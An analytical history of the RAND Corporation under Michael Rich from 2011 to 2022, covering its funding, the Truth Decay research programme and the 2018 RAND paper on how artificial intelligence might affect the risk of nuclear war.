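# RAND under Michael Rich, 2011–2022, and its early work on artificial intelligence

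## What was RAND when Michael Rich took over, and what did he try to change?

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy, mostly for the US government. It began in 1946 as Project RAND (short for "research and development"), a project of the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It became known for its work on nuclear strategy, satellites and computing, and by the 1970s its researchers also studied schools, welfare, criminal justice and health insurance. Michael D. Rich, the fifth person to run RAND, was president and chief executive from 1 November 2011 to 4 July 2022. When he took over, RAND had 11 offices, about 1,700 staff and an annual budget of about $250 million, according to RAND (2011).

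### Who pays, and for what

RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Its biggest client, the federal government, supplied 87 percent of its contract and grant income in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Much of that money comes through an unusual kind of contract.

A federally funded research and development center is a research unit that an outside organization runs for a government department under a long-term arrangement. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government's pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit the scientists it wanted. Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress, that a department may set up a center only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors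 can meet as well. The center can see sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to the department, and never use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Each contract runs for up to five years, and the department can renew it after a review. Federal law exempts the arrangement from the usual competitive bidding.

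RAND had three such centers when Rich took over: Project AIR FORCE, the Arroyo Center for the Army, and the National Defense Research Institute for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other parts of the Pentagon. A disclosure form filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2013) lists all three. RAND had added a fourth, for the Department of Homeland Security, by the time of a later filing with the U.S. House of Representatives (2022). In September 2021, Defense Daily reported, the Air Force gave RAND a contract worth $347.4 million for studies and analysis through March 2027. The contract was sole-source, meaning nobody else bid, and cost-reimbursable, meaning the government pays back what RAND spends. Spread evenly, it comes to about $63 million a year.

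This income is secure, but RAND cannot increase it at will. Congress sets a yearly cap on the staff time that the Defense Department may buy from its centers, and defense officials told government auditors in 2018 that demand far exceeded the cap. Commercial contractors dislike the arrangement. A Pentagon advisory board sided with them in 1997, calling the lack of competition unjustified for much of the work. Another board concluded in 2016 that companies could by then do most of the technical work, but that there were still sound reasons to use the centers in many cases, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. As Gallo notes, the cap does not cover work for other agencies, so RAND had good reason to look beyond the Pentagon if it wanted to grow.

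A larger difficulty is that each contract pays for a particular study. The contract fixes the work, the timetable and the delivery date, and RAND's accounts treat the completed research as a single obligation. This leaves no money for questions that no department has thought to ask or that every department would rather avoid. To study those, RAND needs discretionary funds, which come from gifts and operating income. It spent these funds through RAND Ventures, which supported the 2018 paper on artificial intelligence and nuclear war. RAND had used discretionary funds in this way before Rich took over. Treverton, in *Making Policy in the Shadow of the Future*, credited an earlier programme called Investment in People and Ideas, which drew on donors and on provisions for independent research in RAND's defense contracts.

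The sums were small beside the contract income. These are the figures for Rich's last two full fiscal years, in millions of dollars:

| | Year to September 2020 | Year to September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | 363.9 | 350.8 |
| Contributions | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| Contributions free of donor restrictions | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Payout from funds under the trustees' control | 8.8 | 9.3 |

Gifts in 2021 were less than 5 percent of contract and grant income, excluding two apartment buildings donated for the graduate school. Donors had tied most of the money to a purpose, a date or a permanent endowment. Unrestricted gifts and the trustees' payout together came to about $11 million, or 3 percent of contract and grant income, not counting any operating surplus.

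### An insider's appointment

Rich had spent his whole career at RAND and had helped shape the organisation he took over. He arrived as a summer intern in 1975 and returned the next year, with a law degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, to do research on national security. He headed the National Security Research Division from 1986 to 1993, then was executive vice president, the second-ranking post, until his promotion. In 1995 he and James Thomson, then president, led RAND to adopt a strategy of diversification and growth, which expanded its domestic research and its work abroad.

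Thomson announced in April 2011 that he would step down. A committee of trustees led by the board chairman, Paul Kaminski, ran the search with help from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. Kaminski called Rich "the unanimous choice of our search committee" and said that distinguished leaders from universities, government and business had wanted the job. All of this comes from RAND's announcement, which does not include their names. The committee was presumably content with RAND's direction, since it unanimously chose the deputy of eighteen years even with other candidates available. In a statement that day, Rich promised to extend and strengthen a tradition.

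### Four aims and a yearly test

RAND's biography *Michael D. Rich* is the source of the usual list of Rich's goals: to extend the impact of RAND's work, strengthen the environment for innovation, make the institution more agile and raise its profile. RAND wrote it after he had left, and may have made his goals seem neater in hindsight. His early speeches are better evidence of what worried him.

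Seven months into the job, Rich named two pressures on RAND in *Remarks at the G20 Foreign Policy Think Tank Summit* (Rich, 2012). Policymaking was moving at an ever more frantic pace, and both policymakers and the public were dividing along partisan and ideological lines. He had already asked how RAND could do its job amid polarised debate in a September 2010 talk, *Remarks at the Rotary Club of Beverly Hills* (Rich, 2011). *G20 Foreign Policy Think Tank Summit* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) reported that the think tank directors at the meeting also felt the pressure for speed. They complained that governments and donors wanted answers faster than ever, at some risk to quality. The directors also wanted money for issues that "have not come into focus for policymakers and donors", which is essentially the argument for discretionary funds.

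Rich set RAND an annual test of its impact. In *Making a Difference*, Rich (2014) asked whether RAND was working on issues at or near the top of the policy agenda, whether its research was reaching decisionmakers and the public, and whether policy had improved as a result. Rich (2015) used the same wording in *RAND Year in Review 2014*. By *RAND Year in Review 2016* (Rich, 2017), the questions had become a "three-tier mission test", and the first also covered research that helped to shape the agenda. Rich may not have meant much by the edit, but it matters for uncommissioned work. Under the older wording, even a good study would have failed the first question if nobody in government yet cared about the problem.

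Rich assessed RAND's impact himself, and was still doing so in *RAND's Impact* (Rich 2022), six months before he left. This is normal for an annual review, but it makes the reviews weak evidence that impact grew. They are particularly weak on the third question, since governments seldom announce which report changed their minds.

There is less evidence on the other three aims. For innovation, there is the discretionary research itself and a center for research on racial equity that opened in 2020; RAND (2021) put the investment in that subject at $3 million. For agility, RAND raised money partly to respond quickly to fast-moving events, and it promised donors that it would set aside part of the proceeds for discretionary uses. RAND's general statements about agility don't show whether it became faster, since they include nothing like a comparison of the time from question to finished report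 in 2011 and in 2022. To raise RAND's profile, Rich gave talks, including one at the Commonwealth Club, *Michael Rich, President and CEO, RAND Corporation* (2015), and put his name to Truth Decay, RAND's term for the diminishing role of facts and analysis in American public life.

### How much RAND grew

When Rich announced his retirement in October 2021, RAND said that annual revenue had risen from $250 million to more than $350 million during his tenure. That is growth of 40 percent before inflation, but consumer prices rose by about a fifth over the same decade, so real growth was about 17 percent, or around 1.5 percent a year. Income from contracts and grants had just fallen by $13 million in a year.

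Published figures for RAND's staff differ. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported roughly 1,770 employees in June 2022, only 4 percent more than in 2011, while a profile from APPAM, an association for policy researchers, put the number at about 1,950 in 2021. The two may have counted part-time staff differently. Using the lower count, real revenue per employee rose by about an eighth under Rich. If the higher count is right, the workforce grew almost as fast as real revenue, so RAND became somewhat larger but brought in little more per employee.

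Rich's most ambitious financial move was Tomorrow Demands Today, a campaign launched in March 2020 to raise $400 million, the largest in RAND's history (RAND, 2020). The money was for research priorities, including Truth Decay, as well as the graduate school, new research chairs and a bigger endowment. At the rate of giving in that year's accounts, $400 million was more than two decades' worth of contributions. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, an article from August 2020, called the campaign a "huge bet" for an organisation that had never relied much on philanthropy. By then RAND had raised $143 million, including large gifts made before the public launch, and by October 2021 it had raised more than $190 million. The campaign closed at $466 million in November 2024, more than two years after Rich handed over to Jason Matheny (RAND, 2024). About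 two-fifths of that total had come in by the time Rich announced that he was leaving.

RAND could not spend all of that money as it chose, because the campaign counted grants as well as gifts, including grants from bodies such as the Gates Foundation for research on health, education and safety. RAND's accounts record foundation grants under contracts and grants, not contributions, which helps to explain how the campaign could report $190 million while contributions ran at $16 million or $17 million a year. Rich started the campaign, but most of the benefit came under his successor. In fiscal 2025, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*, contributions reached $59.2 million out of $469.7 million, about an eighth of revenue, compared with roughly 4 percent in 2021.

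### What uncommissioned research could do: gun policy

Rich's favourite example of the value of discretionary money was a review of the evidence on gun laws. RAND began the project, Gun Policy in America, in 2016, after two decades in which the federal government had paid for very little research on the subject. The researchers took common proposals for reducing gun violence, such as tougher background checks and bans on certain weapons, and collected the studies for and against each. Often they found no reliable evidence either way. "Everyone was just shouting into the void," Rich wrote in RAND's *Think Tanks in the Era of Truth Decay* (2020).

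In his telling, the study caught the attention of the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, which formed a consortium to invest up to $50 million in gun violence research. Congress then provided $25 million more. If the study led to both, a modest internal project brought the field new research money worth several times RAND's annual gift income.

The claim about the foundation is plausible. Arnold money has supported RAND's own gun project since June 2018, and Arnold Ventures chose RAND to administer the new research fund, the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research. The funder had probably noticed the review before doing either. But RAND has an interest in the claim, since it gained both a grant and a managing role. The claim about Congress is much weaker. Rich says only that the money came after the review. The vote also followed the February 2018 school shooting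 in Parkland, Florida, and a change of party control in the House of Representatives in January 2019, and either could have moved Congress without any help from RAND. The review did give legislators a careful account of how little anyone knew, which they could use to argue for a research budget, but it is unknown how many did.

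## What is Truth Decay, and how well does the evidence support it?

Truth Decay is RAND's name for what happens when people dispute good evidence, ignore it or cannot tell it from opinion. This differs from the problem in the gun debate, which was a lack of facts. Kavanagh and Rich (2018) set out the idea in *Truth Decay*, a long report published that January. Rich had given talks on the dangers of political polarisation since 2005, according to a RAND interview (2017), and he asked Jennifer Kavanagh, a RAND political scientist, to help him analyse the problem and plan research on it.

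The research for *Truth Decay* began with discussions among about 170 RAND staff, 145 of them researchers, about what the phenomenon was and what caused it. The authors sorted the answers into themes and compared them with more than 250 articles and books. RAND paid for the work from its discretionary funds. The authors describe the report as exploratory, and some parts of its argument rest on much firmer evidence than others.

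### The argument

Truth Decay consists of four trends in American political debate over roughly the past two decades:

- growing disagreement about facts, and about the analysis of facts and data
- a blurring of the line between opinion and fact
- a growing volume of opinion and personal experience relative to fact, which gives them more influence
- falling trust in sources of factual information that people used to respect

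Kavanagh and Rich include disagreement in this list only when it grows while the evidence stays the same or gets stronger. They do not object to healthy scepticism or to scientists revising their conclusions, which happens all the time.

They name four causes, or "drivers". The first is ordinary human bias, such as the habit of accepting information that fits what we already believe. This bias has not changed in recent years, so it can't explain a recent change by itself, but the authors argue that other developments have made it more dangerous. The most important of these is the second driver, the change in how news reaches people. When television news went from two hours a day to 24, the supply of facts did not grow to match, and commentary filled most of the extra time. Social media then let anyone publish to a mass audience, including people who spread falsehoods on purpose. The third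 driver is education. Schools could prepare students for this, but the authors argue that pressure to raise test scores has squeezed out civics and critical thinking. The fourth is polarisation. Americans have sorted themselves by party, place and income into groups that seldom meet, and each group can keep its own version of events.

Certain "agents" make Truth Decay worse for political or commercial gain, sometimes unintentionally. The report lists the media, politicians and government bodies, and foreign states such as Russia. It also lists universities and think tanks, which may publish misleading work because they need publications or want to please a donor.

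*Truth Decay* predicts four kinds of harm: worse public debate, paralysis in Washington, citizens who withdraw from politics, and uncertainty about national policy. These harms reinforce their causes. For instance, people who stop talking to the other side are less likely to agree with it on the facts, and deadlock in Congress deepens the polarisation that helped produce it.

### Vaccines, from cause to consequence

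Vaccines illustrate how the parts of Truth Decay are supposed to fit together. According to the report, Americans largely agreed until about ten years before its publication that the benefits of vaccines outweighed the risks. Then a study that its journal later retracted, and celebrities who campaigned against vaccines, drew attention to supposed dangers. The report calls these people agents, and social media could spread their claims quickly. A parent who believed the claims would tend to dismiss later studies that found no danger, especially if she had never learned to judge a source or if her friends shared her doubts. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 54 percent of respondents said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children, down from 64 percent in 2001. Some parents refused to vaccinate, and measles returned. Parents also lobbied legislatures and school districts to loosen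 the rules. This made a medical question political, which gave each side another reason to hold to its own version of the facts.

The story is plausible, but the evidence for parts of it is weak. Gallup asked how important vaccination was, not whether vaccines were safe, so people could rate it as less important without disputing any fact. Polarisation between the parties doesn't fit the pattern of vaccine refusal well. The states with the highest refusal rates were split equally between those Barack Obama won in 2012 and those Mitt Romney won, and in California refusal was most common in some of the wealthiest and most liberal counties. The public's overall trust in science had not fallen much either. Much of the support comes from separate studies of single links in the chain, such as how hard it is to correct a false belief, so the chain as a whole remains a hypothesis.

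Crime is a better test because it can be measured. Violent crime has fallen since 1993, according to the federal survey of victims that the report uses. Public beliefs about whether crime was rising followed the real trend until about 2000. After that, more and more people said that crime had gone up since the previous year, while the rate kept falling. This is evidence that public beliefs about crime became less accurate. It does not show that people have rejected the statistics, since many may never have seen them.

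The report's third example is genetically modified food. The share of Americans who thought it unsafe to eat rose from 27 percent in 2004 to 57 percent in 2015, although *Truth Decay* acknowledges that changes in the question's wording may explain part of the rise.

The evidence on trust is the most complete. Between 1997 and 2017, the share of Americans who told Gallup they had strong confidence in Congress fell from 22 to 12 percent, and the share for newspapers fell from 35 to 27 percent. But the size of the newspaper decline depends on the final year chosen. In the May 2017 interview with RAND, Kavanagh put trust in newspapers and television news at 20 percent, so about half of the newspaper decline seems to have been reversed in the next poll. *Truth Decay* describes the data on how much opinion the news contains, and how clearly outlets mark it, as much less rigorous.

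### Were earlier eras more factual?

To find out whether any of this was new, Kavanagh and Rich compared the 2000s and 2010s with three earlier periods: the 1880s and 1890s, the 1920s and 1930s, and the 1960s and early 1970s.

| Trend | In the earlier eras | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about facts | The authors found no evidence of an increase | Political and social histories, with little polling before about 1945 |
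| Blurred opinion and fact | Present in all three | Histories of the press, radio and television |
| More opinion relative to fact | Present in all three | The same histories |
| Falling trust | Present, but less severe than now | Histories for the two older eras; polls on government from 1958 and on newspapers from 1973 |

The evidence on journalism is easy to accept. In the 1890s the newspaper owners William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer competed for readers with exaggerated and invented stories, a style known as yellow journalism. Tabloids and opinionated radio hosts followed in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the 1960s the writers of the New Journalism put their own views and experiences into their reporting. However, *Truth Decay* chose these eras by looking for falling trust and reporting that blurred fact and opinion, the easiest trends to observe, so it is not surprising that both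 appear in them.

There is good evidence that distrust is worse now than in the 1960s and 1970s. The share of Americans who trusted the government to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 77 percent in 1964 to 36 percent in 1974, and was 20 percent in 2017. There are no comparable figures for the 1890s or the 1920s.

The finding about disagreement is the most striking and has the least evidence. To detect such a trend, a historian would want answers to the same factual question from two different dates, but regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s. If Americans in the 1890s had increasingly disputed settled facts, no polls would have recorded it, so the missing data cannot show that today's disagreement is new.

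*Truth Decay* also offers evidence from histories of these periods, in which the major disputes it found were mostly about policy and values, such as Prohibition and civil rights. But people also argue about facts when they argue about policy. Farmers who opposed the gold standard in the 1890s believed it was making them poorer, which was a claim about how the economy worked. During the Vietnam War, the government and the press gave increasingly different accounts of the fighting, and both sometimes misused statistics. The report treats this as blurred reporting and a cause of distrust, but a historian could reasonably call it a disagreement about facts.

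Kavanagh and Rich admit that they lack the data for a firm conclusion and ask for archival research. Later summaries omit some of this caution. RAND's *About Truth Decay*, the programme's introductory web page, describes the disagreement as being on a scale "not observed in previous eras" but does not mention how limited the evidence from those eras is.

### What RAND's later studies found

RAND tried to fill some of the gaps. One 2019 study, *News in a Digital Age*, tested whether news had become more opinionated. The researchers used RAND-Lex, software that combines machine learning with text analysis, to measure features of language such as subjectivity and emotional tone, according to infoDOCKET's *New Report From RAND*. They compared newspaper and broadcast television news from before and after 2000, and different kinds of outlet with one another. The material dated from 1989 to 2017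 and came from three newspapers, six television networks and six websites, according to The Hill's *Journalism shifting more to opinion-based content, ‘relies heavily on argumentation and advocacy’*.

Kavanagh, the lead author, concluded that journalism had become more subjective and less detailed about events and their context. The shift was modest in print and stronger in television. Much of the language and tone in the three newspapers had stayed constant for 30 years, according to a RAND summary quoted by Giving Compass. The study supports the finding of a gradual change in style, but it can't show whether readers have become worse at telling opinion from fact, because it didn't measure audiences.

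For another 2019 study, Michael Pollard and Kavanagh surveyed 2,543 Americans aged 21 and over about the reliability of the news, as Owen (2019) reported for Nieman Lab, a journalism research site at Harvard. RAND's *What Americans Think of the News* (2020) found that 41 percent thought the news had become less reliable, 44 percent thought it was as reliable as before, and 15 percent thought it had improved. So most respondents did not think the news had become less reliable. A single survey also can't establish a decline, since it depends on what people remember of older news.

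Two results fit poorly with RAND's own framework. *American News Habits and the Challenge of Truth Decay* (RAND, 2020) found that 74 percent of respondents said they always or sometimes got news from sources whose views differed from their own, and only 9 percent said they never did. If that is accurate, fewer Americans are in political echo chambers than the 2018 report suggests, though RAND warned that people may exaggerate how open-minded they are. The survey also found that 28 percent relied on sources they rated as less reliable. Pollard sensibly concluded that teaching people to recognise good sources would not be enough, because these people could already recognise them.

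He thought they might lack the time. When Rich cited the survey for RAND in October 2020, he stated as fact that they did not have the time or interest to bother.

RAND still kept working on education. It published a report on media literacy in July 2019 and later a set of teaching standards, which NAMLE, an association of media literacy teachers, recommends to its members in *RAND "Truth Decay" Report*. *Truth Decay in Europe*, from RAND's European branch, also states that the data needed to judge the extent of these changes are lacking.

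### Objections to the idea

The report reached a wide audience, and Obama put it on his summer reading list in 2018. Nieman Lab valued it largely as a guide to what researchers still did not know. A review by getAbstract, a commercial summary service, called the authors "apolitical to a fault" because they barely mentioned Donald Trump, then president, whom critics on both left and right considered the leading example of political dishonesty.

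Rich had already answered this in 2017, telling RAND that there was no single culprit and that the problem was bipartisan. Both he and the report cited ratings by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which judged more than 40 percent of the selected statements by congressional leaders of each party to be false or mostly false. Rich conceded that this was not a scientific sample, since PolitiFact picks statements that seem notable or controversial. The objection still has force. The report criticises Obama's promise that people could keep their health plans and George W. Bush's claims about Iraqi weapons, so its authors were willing to discuss presidents. RAND depended on federal contracts and on the trust of both parties, which may have made it reluctant to single out the sitting president.

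The word "decay" is also a problem because it implies a healthier past. Kavanagh and Rich deny that they meant this. They point out that public debate long excluded women and African Americans, and they say there is no clear evidence that politicians are less truthful than they used to be. These concessions are fair, but they mean that the name implies more than the report can support.

It is also hard to know how much of the fall in trust is harmful. Some institutions deserved to lose it, and *Truth Decay* accepts that good investigative reporting can lower trust by exposing wrongdoing. Rich thought distrust could be healthy when it led people to demand transparency and verifiable facts, but harmful when it became a reflex. Polls about confidence in Congress do not separate healthy distrust from reflexive distrust.

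The theory would also be difficult to prove wrong. After reviewing the literature, the authors wrote, "We rejected no hypotheses and discarded no factors as completely irrelevant." They did reclassify some factors. Disinformation began as a consequence and became part of a driver, and polarisation was at one point considered for the definition itself. The framework is useful for organising research, but it predicts very little because almost everything in it can be both cause and effect.

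### Why Rich made it his cause

Part of the reason was the threat to RAND itself. According to a footnote in the 2018 report, the four trends might imperil RAND's mission of improving policy through research and analysis. Even careful studies lose their value if officials and voters stop caring whether a claim is true. Rich made the same point in 2017, but added that the danger to people whose lives depend on policy mattered more.

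By October 2020 Rich was putting it much more strongly. A friend and former chairman of RAND's board had told him that RAND's founders set out to address the existential threat of their time, the Soviet Union and its nuclear arsenal, and that Truth Decay was the existential threat of the present. "That, unfortunately, is the truth," Rich wrote for RAND.

The evidence does not support a comparison with nuclear war. The report's clearest estimates of harm concern political paralysis, and Truth Decay is only one contributor to that. The 2013 government shutdown cost about $20 billion, or roughly a tenth of one percent of that year's national output. Rich's better argument was that a democracy that cannot govern may not last. That loss would be far greater, but it is much harder to measure or to trace to disputes over facts.

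Rich had an institutional interest too. His remedy was more objective analysis, which he called RAND's "stock in trade", and the same article mentioned RAND's fundraising campaign. This doesn't mean he was insincere, since he had been warning about polarisation for 15 years by then.

### The programme after Rich

RAND created a Michael D. Rich Chair for Countering Truth Decay in 2022. Ray Block, a Pennsylvania State University political scientist who studies race, public opinion and voting, started as its first holder in February 2023 (RAND, 2023). That August, RAND researchers Williams and McCulloch (2023) extended the idea to defence and intelligence, arguing in *Truth Decay and National Security* that the declining role of facts was eroding national security.

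Five years after the original report came out, Rich told an audience in Santa Monica that its analysis "still holds up pretty well", the Santa Monica Daily Press reported. He still called the problem the most consequential challenge in public life. Block said at the same event that RAND was now concentrating on how people think and act as members of groups, the level between individuals and government.

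In July 2026 the programme's web page still listed the four trends and four drivers from 2018, with examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. It did not mention AI-generated text, images or video, although these would fit easily under its heading of changes in the information system. The page was a general introduction, so RAND may well cover the subject elsewhere. The only funding the page listed was discretionary, so Truth Decay had to compete for money with RAND's other uncommissioned research.

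## How did RAND think AI might affect the risk of nuclear war?

RAND also used its discretionary money to study how artificial intelligence might affect nuclear deterrence. In April 2018 it published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) as a Perspective, its format for short expert views on a policy issue. Edward Geist, a historian of Russia who specialises in nuclear security, and Andrew Lohn, an electrical engineer, looked ahead to 2040. They concluded that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon, and possibly even if it didn't work very well.

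The paper was part of Security 2040, an initiative that Rich launched to study the security risks of the coming decades. RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security, directed by Andrew Parasiliti, managed it, with funding from RAND Ventures. The RAND brochure *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon* lists two related projects, on 3D printing and the accelerating pace of life, and later studies planned on quantum computing and the future battlefield.

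### Three workshops

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017:

| Date and place | Participants | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May, Santa Monica | 16, many of them RAND researchers | Imagine future nuclear rivalries and where AI might enter them |
| 25 May, San Francisco | 19, including AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories | Debate missile tracking, AI advice and arms control |
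| 9 June, Arlington | 15, including staff from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department | Decide how a government should respond |

The first group worked from scenarios. In one, Russia gained a large nuclear advantage over the United States after an arms treaty collapsed. In another, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to force an invading Indian army to withdraw, and went unpunished.

All three workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made officials more candid, but it also prevents readers from judging a claim by the speaker's expertise. The workshops had 50 places in all, and the paper doesn't say how many people held each view or how probable any outcome was. Geist and Lohn also warn that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than is usual in their fields, so people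 who expected AI to change little may have been underrepresented. The workshops were a reasonable way to collect arguments, but they can't show what experts in general believed.

### What keeps nuclear rivals from attacking

Deterrence means threatening retaliation to dissuade an adversary from attacking you or your allies. The threat is believable only if some weapons, called a second-strike force, would survive a surprise attack. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable as enemy weapons grew more accurate, so the United States, Russia and China put missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, which are harder to find.

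Strategic stability exists when adversaries have no significant incentive to act provocatively. Geist and Lohn distinguish three kinds:

- First-strike stability: no state can attack out of the blue without serious fear of devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability: rivals can get through a confrontation, such as the Cuban missile crisis, without escalating to war.
- Arms race stability: neither side has a military advantage big enough to exploit, so neither needs to build more weapons to catch up.

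A policy that reduces one risk of nuclear war can increase another. The threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack, but in a crisis it could turn a false alarm into a war. In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Because the response was not automatic, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could judge that the system was wrong and report a malfunction.

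### Why belief can be enough

The paper's central claim is that AI can be destabilising if a rival merely believes that it works. Suppose one country builds a system to find another's mobile missiles. The second country can't inspect the system, so it has to plan for the possibility that its missiles are exposed. It might build more missiles, or prepare to launch as soon as it detects an attack. Either choice makes the first country less safe, even if the system could never have found the missiles.

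Defense One highlighted this argument when the paper appeared, in *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). In RAND's popular account, which the World Economic Forum republished as *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, Geist said more simply that new AI capabilities might give people "itchier trigger fingers".

The best evidence in the paper comes from Russia. In 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a plan for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would cross the ocean by itself and destroy a coastal target. Russia was also reinvesting in large silo-based missiles, which it had once planned to abandon. Such missiles are unlikely to survive a first strike without protection, so a government that relies on them is under pressure to launch early. Geist and Lohn attribute these choices to fear of American missile defences and precision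 weapons. This supports the general mechanism, since Russia was responding to what the United States might become able to do, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which was only one of Russia's worries.

The attacker's doubts are another difficulty for the claim. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) pointed out that even a small chance of one weapon surviving might be enough to deter a first strike. To strike, an attacker would need great confidence in its AI, far more than a defender would need to fear it. Both arguments can be right, in which case the most likely danger is that a nervous defender adopts a hair-trigger policy against an attack that nobody intends to make.

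Geist and Lohn go further and suggest that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works. They don't establish this, and a system that could find every missile would remove the threat of retaliation, which seems at least as dangerous.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

The paper sorted opinion at the workshops into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI, mainly because the data were poor and decoys would fool it. "Alarmists" thought AI would expose existing nuclear forces or frighten the countries that owned them, and many of them wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions entirely. "Subversionists" concentrated on how easily an enemy could trick an AI system. A country that can fool the system hunting its missiles has less to fear, but one that thinks it can fool its enemy's warning system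 might risk an attack.

The paper reports disagreement among both the AI experts and the nuclear strategists, although RAND's popular account presents the AI experts as sceptics and the strategists as the people who answered them. Views did follow profession to some extent in San Francisco, where a group made up mostly of nuclear experts decided that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group included a specialist in generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. This group disagreed, arguing that most machine learning can be fooled, so countries would be able to hide their launchers.

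The paper also considers four futures for AI: a plateau, steady progress, a sudden but limited jump, and superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. Geist and Lohn focused on steady progress and the limited jump. They treated the two as nearly the same by 2040, since both lead to AI that beats humans at some tasks but still makes mistakes.

| Camp | Capable but fallible AI | Superintelligence |
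|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Too little data and too hard a problem for it to matter much | Unlikely, but probably safer than humans |
| Alarmists | Even a poor system would alarm rivals, and it might fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
| Subversionists | Enemies could make it fail, which might help or harm stability | Hard for enemies to subvert and for anyone to control |

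The paper set superintelligence aside because it would make the nuclear question trivial. A benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war, and a hostile one would have many other ways to kill everyone. The paper also said that most AI experts did not consider superintelligence imminent or inevitable. Leaving it out was a defensible way to limit a short paper, but it ignored the period before superintelligence arrives. A government that believed a rival was about to build one might have a strong reason to threaten or attack that rival first. By the paper's own reasoning, this belief would be dangerous even if it were false.

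### Finding and hitting mobile launchers

The paper's most detailed case is about missiles that move by road or rail. To destroy one, an attacker has to find it, recognise it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves far. AI could help most with the first two steps. The US military had already tried this in the late 1980s with the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers.

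Even an exact location soon goes out of date. If a launcher can drive in any direction at speed *v*, then after time *t* it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)², which grows with the square of the time. This formula is not in the paper, but it shows why flight time matters so much. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 6.7 kilometres in ten minutes, so the attacker must cover about 140 square kilometres. With a flight time of two minutes, the area is less than 6 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas in practice. The time is counted from the last update the weapon receives, so a weapon that can be redirected in flight has less ground to cover.

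Geist and Lohn report these numbers for a single launcher:

| Weapon | Number needed |
|---|---|
| W88 warhead (475 kilotons) on a submarine-launched Trident II missile, ten-minute flight | 3 |
| W76 warhead (100 kilotons) | 5 |
| Accurate nuclear cruise missile fired from nearby | 1 or 2 |

At these rates, an attack on 100 scattered launchers would need 300 W88s or 500 W76s. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use them is much more believable. The numbers come from a RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, which the paper cites as unpublished research, so readers can't check how fast the model assumes a launcher moves or how much a different speed would change the results.

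If the model is roughly right, an attacker would need weapons close to the launchers as well as better AI. The defender would notice the weapons arriving, and might feel it had to use its missiles or lose them. But countries can count weapons near a border, so Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep them a certain distance away. This is one of the paper's more practical ideas, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a rival's software.

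Later research mostly supports their view that the task is hard. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that an attacker would have to track launchers all over a large country at once and strike them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Satellites are improving, but Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculated that ordinary cameras can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time because of darkness and cloud, so constant tracking needs radar. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each additional large radar satellite would cost about $1 billion, whereas a small commercial one now costs $5 million to $10 million.

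The saving is smaller than it looks. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite surveys about a hundredth of the area a large one would have covered, so matching one large satellite would still cost $500 million to $1 billion. The main advantage of using many small satellites is that they can observe more places more often. The defender also has cheap countermeasures. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary lorry from the outside, and nobody could have used satellite images to pick it out among the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads.

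The danger may be greatest when launchers leave their bases. Russia and China keep them in garrison in peacetime, according to pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so tracking matters only once a country has gone on alert. Fetter and Sankaran add that an attacker who could detect preparations to disperse might be tempted to strike before the launchers got away. That temptation is a problem for crisis stability even if the attacker can't track launchers continuously.

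Governments have pursued the capability despite these difficulties, as Geist and Lohn expected. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* described growing American spending on AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that the major powers were also using this work to learn how to combine AI with other military technology, partly because they feared falling behind.

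### AI as an adviser

The other case is a decision support system, software that advises the people who make the final decision. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders who had seen this might trust its advice as much as a human adviser's, or more. People already let software choose their driving routes and arrange their meetings, and its success at such tasks could give them unjustified confidence in it during a nuclear crisis. Older participants tended to doubt that leaders would ever listen to a computer about nuclear war, while younger ones could imagine becoming comfortable with such advice.

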